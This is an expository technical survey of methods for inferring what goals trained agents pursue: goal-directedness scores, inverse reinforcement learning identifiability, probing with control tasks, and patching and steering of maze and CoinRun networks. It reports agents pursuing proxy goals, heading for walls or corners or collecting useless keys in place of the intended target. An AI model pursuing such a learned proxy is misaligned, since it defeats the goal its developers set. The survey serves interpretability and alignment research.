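Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, where a lower score means a better fit. A path to the goal's old location scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so the test classified it as goal-directed with high confidence. Another path, which imitated a network that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere, scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, leaving a 7% probability that it came from an agent. The test separated the two paths as intended, but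 the researchers had built them to be clear cases. They acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to specify.

The five-square corridor shows how the test can be inconclusive. If devices step right with a fixed probability $p$, and every value of $p$ is equally likely, their average likelihood for two steps right is $\int_0^1 p^2\,dp=0.33$. If the agent family weights the coin and wall rewards equally, its average on the moved-coin level is 0.38. The two families nearly tie because "always step right" describes the run about as well as "get to the wall". A better test would use levels where the route to the wall twists, so that no simple reaction would produce it.

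### Measuring how strongly behavior points to a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the verdict with a score. Their maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$ than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big].$$

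Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. $\pi_\beta$ follows the Boltzmann rule for $U$, with Q-values that allow for the agent's future errors. It is the most random policy that achieves a given level of $U$, so using it requires no assumption about the agent beyond how much utility it gets. To find the best $\beta$, one raises it while the agent gets more utility than $\pi_\beta$ and lowers it while the agent gets less.

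In one example, a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for cheese and −1 for none, the best fit is $\beta=\log 2$. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69.

An agent that makes a single choice between left and right and always goes right scores 0.69 for both the coin and the right-hand side if the coin is always on the right. If the coin is equally often on either side, the agent still scores 0.69 for the right-hand side but 0 for the coin, since no value of $\beta$ predicts its choices better than chance. If the coin is always on the left, the agent's coin score returns to 0.69, because $\beta$ may be negative and so consistent avoidance counts as much as pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues note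 that giving the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than random would fix this.

A high score requires a goal that is hard to reach by accident. In a gridworld with a cliff, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell as the goal area grew from one square to four, because more policies did well on that reward. The score stayed high when the algorithm could search for the utility function itself, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal fitted it better.

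MEG also does not reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the agent's movements affect whether it gets the coin only through the position it ends up in, so that position will always score at least as high as getting the coin.

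Training can lead an agent to pursue a means to a goal even when that means is useless. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where opening a chest used up a key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

The score also depends on which variables are measured. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, which reveals nothing about its goal. A low score may mean only that nobody measured the right variable, or that the agent is not capable enough for its behavior to show its goal, so some researchers adjust for capability. The score applies only to the situations where it was measured. Two nearly identical policies can get very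 different scores if one different early move takes them to different parts of the environment.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 exactly which rewards make a policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem. Write the reward of each state as a vector $R$, let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ be the table for the policy. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

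$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

These inequalities mean that in no state would the agent gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. Usually infinitely many reward functions satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy is optimal under it.

Amin and Singh separate two sources of this ambiguity. Some rewards differ only in their units or by a constant, and they lead to the same behavior in every environment. Others lead to the same behavior in the environments the observer has seen, but would lead to different behavior in some other environment. In one of their mazes, an agent takes the shortest path to square X and passes through square Y on the way. It may value only X, or it may also value Y a little, and moving the walls can reveal which.

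They prove that an observer who can design environments freely can eliminate this second kind of ambiguity. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or switch to the other. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives that state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. Because one environment can test many states at once, the number of environments needed to find the reward of $d$ states to within $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

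The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every environment, including ones with unrealistic physics, and it must have a fixed, non-constant reward that depends only on the state. The observer must be able to choose any transition probabilities and see what the agent would do in every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtain a similar result for agents whose choices include a known kind of randomness. An observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

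A trained network usually violates the optimality assumption. If an experimenter changed CoinRun so that jumping teleported the character to the coin, the network would probably keep playing as before, because nothing in training prepared it for this change. Its behavior would reveal little about its goal. Moving the coin is a better experiment because it separates the two goals without changing the controls or physics.

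### Telling a bad planner from a different goal

If an agent may be imperfect in unknown ways, more environments don't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the product of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. At least three absurd pairs always fit:

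- a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that greedily maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does;
- a planner that greedily minimizes immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

These explanations are among the simplest available, because anyone who has a description of the policy can build each of them with a few extra lines of code. A realistic account of a person is more complex because it has to specify all of that person's biases. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost no complexity, so observers can't use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as reasonable planning, and that they can't get those assumptions from the behavior.

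The argument was about people, but it applies to networks as well. Reversing both the goal and the planner doesn't change predictions about the same network, since the two descriptions always predict the same actions. The difference matters when the planner changes, for example through further training. A coin-seeker with a faulty planner (a knowing-doing gap) would get better at reaching coins, while a competent wall-seeker (proxy pursuit) would get better at reaching walls. An observer who concludes that the CoinRun agent isn't after the coin is making a plausible assumption about its planner, that an agent able to dodge enemies could also steer toward a coin.

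### Wrong choice rules and unknown beliefs

Even a sensible choice rule will be somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard rules tolerate, assuming unlimited data. If the observer assumes the agent is perfectly optimal, any deviation can lead to a wrong reward. The Boltzmann rule tolerates more errors. An observer who uses the wrong $\beta$ still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. If only the optimal policies need to be right, the agent just has to take the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. A third rule assumes the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. The reward inferred under this rule can still rank policies correctly if the weight on the bonus is wrong, but not if the rule is wrong in any other way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in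 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also includes this last result.

None of the three rules guarantees the right answer if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of the environment. Suppose an agent chooses a coin one step away over a gem five steps away. If $\gamma=0.9$, the gem must be worth less than about 1.5 coins to the agent. If $\gamma=0.5$, it could be worth almost 16 coins. Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with $\gamma=0.999$, but the finished network may not weigh delays the same way. Skalse and Abate require an exact match, however, and expect small errors in the discount factor or environment model to do only limited damage.

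Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict its behavior in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows what the agent maximizes and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment, but that the observer doesn't know the causal model behind those predictions. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. In training, the first treatment succeeds in 60% of cases and the second in 40%. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Two causal models fit the training data perfectly, but for these patients one predicts success rates of 80% for the first treatment and 20% for the second, while the other predicts 40% and 80%. Even if the observer knows the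 AI's goal, the AI could therefore prefer either treatment, depending on which model it uses.

The observer can sometimes rule out a choice. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this, and it is easier to meet if the new circumstances were common in training.

### Which goals trained agents adopt

Many goals are consistent with an agent's behavior in training, so it helps to know which of them training tends to produce, which in effect supplies the prior over rewards. Brown and Young provide evidence about this from their maze agents. They used the Boltzmann rule to fit each agent's scores to its choices between 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. Some objects had colors or shapes that no agent had trained on.

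Early preferences persisted and affected what the agents learned later. When the targets in both stages of training shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the second target's new feature less than it would have without the overlap. For example, an agent that learned to seek red crosses and then black crosses would care more about crosses and learn less about black. Reversing the order of two such targets could change the final preferences considerably. Something similar may have happened within a single stage of training in CoinRun, where the agent had little reason to learn about the coin once going right earned the reward.

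Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their model assigns a value to each color and shape and simulates how training on a target raises the values of its features, with some spillover to other features. It has 57 adjustable parameters, shared across 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distractor object present. When Brown and Young fitted these parameters only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well overall, so order effects explain only a small part of the variation.

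All of these agents had the same architecture and training algorithm, and each sequence of targets had only one training run. The scores also combine what an agent values with what it can detect. Black had the weakest influence of any feature, which could mean that the agents learned to value black less or that their networks detected it less clearly.

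## Decoding what a network represents and how precisely

Behavior alone doesn't show whether Brown and Young's maze agents value black less or detect it less clearly. A probe could help settle this, but either a good or a blurred result can come from the probe rather than the network.

### Building and checking a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method as two separate training runs. The first trains the network $f$ on its own task. Researchers then freeze $f$, run it on many inputs $x$, record the activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and train a classifier to predict some property $z$ from them. For a linear probe on a vector of activations $h$, the predicted probabilities are

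$$\hat z=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. What counts is the probe's accuracy on inputs outside its training data. In a game, this split should be by level and not by time step. Successive frames of one run are nearly identical, so a probe could get a test frame right by memorizing its neighbors.

In a language model, researchers also have to choose which token (a word or piece of a word) to read. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model a list of subtasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and tried to decode which one it was about to carry out. They summed the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, inserted the sum into a second run of the same model, and asked it to describe the operation. The description matched the upcoming subtask about 60% of the time when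 they read the heads at the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90% of the time when they read them at the indentation of the next line. This readout didn't work with the full activations at the same layers, which include the output of these heads and everything else. A probe may therefore fail only because it reads the wrong token or the wrong activations. Trying many places and reporting the best result can overstate how well the subtask can be decoded, unless researchers choose the place using separate data.

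A flexible, nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk while probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing which label goes with which word. They call the accuracy on the real task minus that on the control task *selectivity*.

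| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate, but the large nonlinear one could have scored almost as well by memorizing. Accuracy can also mislead when researchers compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognizing individual words.

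A control task must preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a model's reasoning will lead to a right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing how early a state comes. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for a coin probe in CoinRun would shuffle the labels among frames taken at the same distance from the end wall. A probe that had only learned to recognize the wall would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

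A probe may also succeed because the answer is easy to read from the input itself. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) count a representation as learned only if the same simple kind of readout fails on the raw input. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a deterministic network's activations can't contain information that is absent from its complete input, so a probe can only show how the network has reorganized that information.

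None of these checks shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes could read a property even from networks trained on data where that property made no difference to the task. In others, researchers removed a property that probes could read easily, and the network's performance didn't necessarily drop much. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the features a truth probe weighted most and the features that most affected the model's answer overlapped by only about 12%.

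### A language model's map of a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on text mazes from 7×7 to 15×15 cells. The model saw the whole maze and chose one step at a time after some reasoning. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

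The researchers recorded activations at three tokens just before the model's reasoning and three just after it. Their probe took these activations and a cell's coordinates as input and classified the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space, or outside the maze. Running the probe on every cell produced a map. A nonlinear probe labeled around 70% of cells correctly, peaking at 75.7% on 11×11 mazes, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly.

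The linear probe's failure is weak evidence for this, because of how the coordinates enter the calculation. The probe's score for label $c$ at cell $(x,y)$ is

$$s_c=w_c\cdot h+a_c x+b_c y+k_c.$$

Within one maze, $h$ is the same for every cell, so the difference $s_{\text{goal}}-s_{\text{open}}$ changes by a constant amount with each step to the right. Its value at the goal is therefore the average of its values at the cells to the left and right. If the probe correctly labels both of those cells as open, the difference is negative at both, so it is also negative at the goal. The probe therefore can't correctly label all three cells when the goal lies between two open ones, however simply the network stores the goal's position. A fairer linear test would predict the goal's coordinates directly from $h$. When the researchers probed for a single number, the distance to the goal, the linear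 probe did nearly as well as the nonlinear one, with average errors of 3.40 and 3.16 steps before reasoning.

The decoded maps were blurred. The nonlinear probe correctly labeled the goal cell 83–99% of the time and the agent's cell 72–100% of the time, depending on maze size, but it also gave these labels to neighboring cells. The cell it rated most likely for each was on average less than two steps from the right one, even in the largest mazes. The probe decoded walls less clearly.

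Some of this blur may come from the probe. A 15×15 maze has 225 cells and only one goal, and the researchers repeated the rarer labels in the training data until all labels were equally common. This makes a probe more likely to label uncertain cells as the goal. Probes trained on a single maze size were more precise about the agent and the goal, but missed them more often in larger mazes. The study also has no control task, so it is unclear how much of the map the probe could have produced from other regularities in the mazes.

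After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, and the agent and the goal became harder to locate, but the next move became easier to decode. The researchers trained a separate decoder to predict the next ten moves at once, so that it couldn't base later moves on its earlier predictions. It got the first move right in 41.5% of runs using activations from before reasoning and in 66.5% using activations from after it. It got all of the first five moves right slightly more often with the earlier activations, in 7.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the emphasis from the surroundings and the longer route to the immediate choice.

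Guessing at random among four directions would predict all five moves correctly only 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is too easy to beat. Suppose the four directions are equally common as first moves and the agent repeats its previous move 60% of the time. Guessing "right" for all five moves would then be correct in $0.25\times0.6^4=3.2\%$ of runs, without using the activations.

Predictable moves also aren't necessarily planned. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that decodable information about the future may reflect anticipation, or just information that is useful for the current prediction. If a network represents only that the goal is up and to the right, a decoder can predict several future moves from that. The researchers checked whether the decoder was solving the mazes itself and found that a larger decoder was not consistently better, but with only 3,000 training runs,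 the larger one may have overfitted.

### Mistakes that fit the agent's own map

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the agent's wrong moves came from a mistaken internal map. They placed the agent and the goal in their most likely decoded cells and worked out the best moves on the resulting map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the mazes with the most walls to 88.4% in sparse ones. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

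This figure needs a baseline, because a wrong move can fit a wrong map by chance. In open space, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal. Chance matches should be most common in sparse mazes, where the fit was best. One could estimate how many matches are due to chance by displacing the goal at random, by as much as the probe typically misplaces it, and counting how many wrong moves fit the resulting map.

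The real maze also explained the agent's behavior better than the decoded map. Averaged over maze sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal in the real maze and 82.5% on the map. If the agent were acting on exactly the map the probe recovered, the map's percentage should have been higher. The map did score higher than the real maze once the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

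The model may not depend on the activations that the probe reads, because it can look at the maze in the prompt again. Sen Sharma and colleagues similarly propose that their coding model repeatedly works out its current subtask from the instructions and the code so far instead of carrying it forward. In the maze study, replacing activations at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at all layers did change it, both at the maze tokens and at the token just before the answer. These results leave unclear whether the blurred map at the other tokens affects the model's choices.

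### A useless key

In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It did so in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The prompt still explained that keys open doors, and it told the model to take as few steps as possible. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

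Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the stated task doesn't always suppress this association. The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half of all possible moves in open space bring the agent closer to any given spot, and because over 97% of the model's moves were optimal, which left few bad moves to count. The preference for the route with the key is stronger evidence if the model didn't already favor that side. The researchers ran the same maze without the key, but they reported how much the paths overlapped, not how often the model took each route.

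These results could reflect a second goal, a mistaken belief that the key would be needed, or a distraction. The model sometimes moved toward the key without ending up with it, which looks more like distraction than pursuit of a goal. But it took the key more often when doing so had no downside, as one would expect if it had a weak second goal.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test that could help. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its behavior. By this standard, the CoinRun agent that runs past coins did not intend to get the coin, because it behaves the same when the coin is guaranteed. An experimenter could try a similar test in the maze study, where a line in the prompt states whether the agent is carrying a key. The experimenter would set that line to "true" from the start and leave the key in the maze. An agent that wanted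 to have a key should then stop pursuing the one in the maze, while an agent drawn to the symbol should keep going toward it. An agent that wanted as many keys as possible would also keep going, so a further test could relabel the letter K as a decoration. Until someone runs such tests, the agent's behavior toward the key is evidence of a bias in the model's choices but not of a second goal.

### Decoding the feedback signal

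Decoding what a network has learned about which outcomes are good is harder than decoding a fact about its surroundings, such as the position of a goal in a maze. It is easier when the agent has a critic, because researchers can study the critic's estimates directly. Langosco and colleagues analyzed which pixels affected the CoinRun critic's estimate and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. But the policy had learned a different proxy than the critic had, so even a perfect readout of the critic would have given the wrong destination for the agent.

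Language models usually have no such output. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to recover the feedback signal from the activations of tuned models. They used reinforcement learning to train three small models of 70 to 160 million parameters to write positive continuations of film reviews. The reward came from adding up people's sentiment ratings of individual words, which ranged from −4 to +4, so the researchers knew exactly what training had rewarded.

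A sparse autoencoder converted activations from the five layers that had changed most during tuning into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing a neutral word with a positive or negative one shifted these features, and the size of the shift served as the model's implicit rating of the word. A probe then learned to predict these ratings.

The decoded ratings correlated only weakly with the true ones, with rank correlations of 0.093, 0.042 and 0.023. Only the highest was statistically distinguishable from zero. The decoded ratings had the correct sign for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. In one model, "great" had a decoded rating of 1.0 and a true rating of 3.1, while "precious" had a decoded rating of −0.81 and a true rating of 2.7. The errors were larger for words that the model seldom wrote. When the researchers tuned models on pairs of better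 and worse responses and used a probe to predict only the sign of the feedback, it was at least 99.8% accurate.

This looks like imprecise encoding, because the direction is right but the amounts are wrong, and the errors are largest where training gave the least practice. But a poor probe could produce the same pattern, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe on five layers might miss fine distinctions the network makes. The probe may also have detected something the model learned before tuning, since a language model learns from ordinary text that "awful" is negative. The baseline was a probe with random weights, but comparing the tuned model with the same model before tuning would show more clearly what the feedback added.

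Later work by Sen Sharma and colleagues used a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, and a readout that describes an upcoming operation in words instead of rating single tokens. They also showed that inserting the same vector into a program in a different language usually triggers the same operation there. But their main experiments decode subtasks that the prompt assigned, so they don't show what the model would aim for if its instructions conflicted with its training.

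### Telling a blurred target from a proxy

Suppose an agent that should go to a target often ends up somewhere else. It may have a blurred copy of the right goal, or it may be pursuing a landmark that always stood next to the target in training. To tell these apart, an experimenter can vary the positions of the target and the landmark separately and fit

$$\text{stopping point}=a\cdot\text{target}+b\cdot\text{landmark}+\text{error}.$$

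If the target and the landmark always coincide, the data determine only the sum $a+b$. Once they vary independently, an agent that pursues the target but represents it imprecisely should have $a$ near 1 and $b$ near 0, with scattered errors. An agent that pursues the landmark should instead have $a$ near 0 and $b$ near 1.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. They are positions in a corridor.

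| Target | Landmark | Blurred target | Proxy | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The agent with the blurred target always misses by one square, but its errors are unrelated to the landmark, and the fit gives $a=1$ and $b=0$. The proxy agent makes no errors when the target and the landmark coincide, so in training it would look like the better of the two. When the target and the landmark are in different places, it misses by six squares, always toward the landmark, and the fit gives $a=0$ and $b=1$. For the mixed agent, both coefficients are 0.5. It may have merged the target and the landmark into one goal or may be compromising between two goals, and its stopping points don't show which.

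The test covers only the rival features that someone thought to vary, so the "blurred" agent's errors could correlate perfectly with a feature missing from the table.

An agent's copy of the target can also be blurred in one particular feature, as when its copy of "red cross" is imprecise about the color. Offering the exact target next to a near miss helps distinguish this agent from one that pursues crosses of any color. The agent with the blurred copy should still prefer a red cross to an orange one, and an orange one to a blue one, while the other agent should be indifferent. If color has no effect on the choice, "a completely blurred red cross" and "any cross" describe the same goal. The yellow-line agent that Langosco and colleagues trained never faced such a choice in their test, because neither object was the exact target. A choice between a yellow line and a yellow gem would have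 shown whether shape still affected its choice.

Imprecise encoding is a claim about what the network represents, so it also needs evidence from inside the network. If the agent acts on an imprecise representation of the target, errors in the decoded target should predict the agent's errors in the same game level. When the probe places the target one square too far left, the agent should tend to stop one square too far left. Random probe errors would not predict the agent's behavior in this way. The comparison between wrong moves and decoded maps in gpt-oss-20b uses the same logic, but it concerns the model's representation of where the goal is, not its representation of what to look for.

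## Testing whether a represented goal controls action

If a probe's errors predict an agent's errors, the agent may be acting on the information that the probe reads, or both sets of errors could have a common cause, such as a cluttered level. Intervening on the activations can help distinguish these possibilities.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Let $h(x)$ be a layer's activations when the network processes input $x$, and let $h_S(x)$ be the part under test, such as a few channels. The three usual edits are:

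| Method | Edit | If behavior changes as predicted | If it does not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | $h_S(x)\leftarrow h_S(x')$ | Whatever differs between the two inputs in $h_S$ can affect the action | The network may not use $h_S$ here, or another copy may outweigh it |
| Steering | $h(x)\leftarrow h(x)+\alpha v$ | Moving the activations along $v$ can push the action that way | The direction may be wrong, $\alpha$ may be too small, or the signal may already have its full effect |
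| Ablation | $h(x)\leftarrow h(x)-(\hat v\cdot h(x))\,\hat v$ | The action depended on this component for these inputs | The network can manage without it on these inputs, perhaps because it has a backup |

Here $x'$ is another input, $v$ is a direction in the space of activations, $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit, and $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. Researchers often get $v$ by subtracting the activations on one kind of input from those on another. They can also ablate by setting activations to zero or to their average.

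*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising copies activations from a normal run into a corrupted one to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies corrupted activations into a normal run to test whether the originals were necessary. Suppose that either of two components is enough to make an agent turn toward a coin. Corrupting one changes nothing, because the other still works, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the turn back. If the agent needs both components, corrupting one stops the turn, and restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back.

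*Position* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) argues that a positive result is evidence that intervening at this location changes the behavior under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that the researchers have found the mechanism behind the behavior, or that the edit will work on other inputs.

### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The most detailed study of an agent's goal using these methods examined a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to guide a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. The network's input is an image of the whole maze, and it has no memory. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. These layers apply the same small filters across the image, so their activations form grids that preserve the maze's layout. In training, the network received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top-right 5×5 region.

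In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a single "decision square", unless one route is part of the other. The researchers recorded runs in 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the region where it appeared in training.

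A logistic regression that used three distances predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the corner, and when it was closer to the decision square, whether measured in steps or in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts.

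The straight-line effect is surprising, because only the number of steps should matter to an agent that maximizes discounted reward. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for the effect is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy only to 81.7%, while leaving out the cheese's distance from the corner lowers it to 75.9%. The effect was also absent or reversed in four of 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes.

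These statistics can't show whether the network has two goals or one blurred goal, such as "cheese, preferably near the top right". To find out, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16×16 activations each. They inspected the channels by eye and found eleven with positive activations at the cheese's position. When they moved the cheese, the positive activations moved with it.

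They then patched these eleven channels with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. This second case is the control, which measures how much patching disrupts the network when the information about the cheese stays the same. The channels therefore affect the choice largely, but not only, through the cheese's location.

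Another check gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, patching changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the source maze had its cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so those channels showed no sign of carrying the cheese's location. The many corridor squares in the average, where the mouse has no real choice, probably dilute the effect. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are weaker than one would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

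### Redirecting the mouse

Next, the researchers edited just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting a single position in channel 55 (one of the eleven channels) to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The edit worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner and often failed elsewhere. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and computed a score for the direct path to each square,

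$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the right step at each of the $t$ squares along the way. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are not success rates. At a constant 0.647 per step, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without any wrong move only about 1% of the time. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

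*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's original online account, describes the edit as modifying the network's goals while it runs. But the edit probably changes where the network represents the cheese as being, while the goal of reaching cheese stays the same.

Another of the team's experiments fits this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, with the mouse at the start. When they subtracted this vector throughout a run, the mouse became much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, it behaved as if the cheese weren't there. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. So subtracting the vector seems to cancel the signal for cheese at a particular place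 rather than weaken a general attraction to cheese. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, which suggests that subtracting the cheese vector does more than damage the network.

Adding the cheese vector had no effect on how often the mouse chose the cheese. The online account suggests that the network already detects the cheese well enough that a stronger signal adds nothing. If so, the mouse notices the cheese and passes it anyway, as motivational divergence predicts. That hypothesis also predicts that weakening the rival goal will change where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues made a second vector from a maze whose paths reached farther into the top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there, possibly because the vector captures only part of what draws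 the mouse to the corner.

The network represents the intended target, and this representation partly controls where the mouse goes. A competing tendency to head for the corner also affects its path. This account is simplified, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither place.

Language models show a similar separation between representing something and acting on it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show that the model represented the request as harmful.

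### Where the choice becomes visible

A follow-up analysis of the maze network examined its last convolutional layer, where several channels each favor movement in one direction, including one that favors going right. When this channel was highly active at the decision square, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, whether or not the cheese was in the region where it was placed during training. When the cheese was in that region, going right always led to it. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went right toward the cheese in 33% of mazes and right toward the corner in 65%.

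The final layers turn votes into moves just as reliably in unfamiliar mazes, but the votes often point to the corner instead of the cheese. The choice between the two must therefore happen in or before the layer that holds the votes. We don't yet know what determines the votes.

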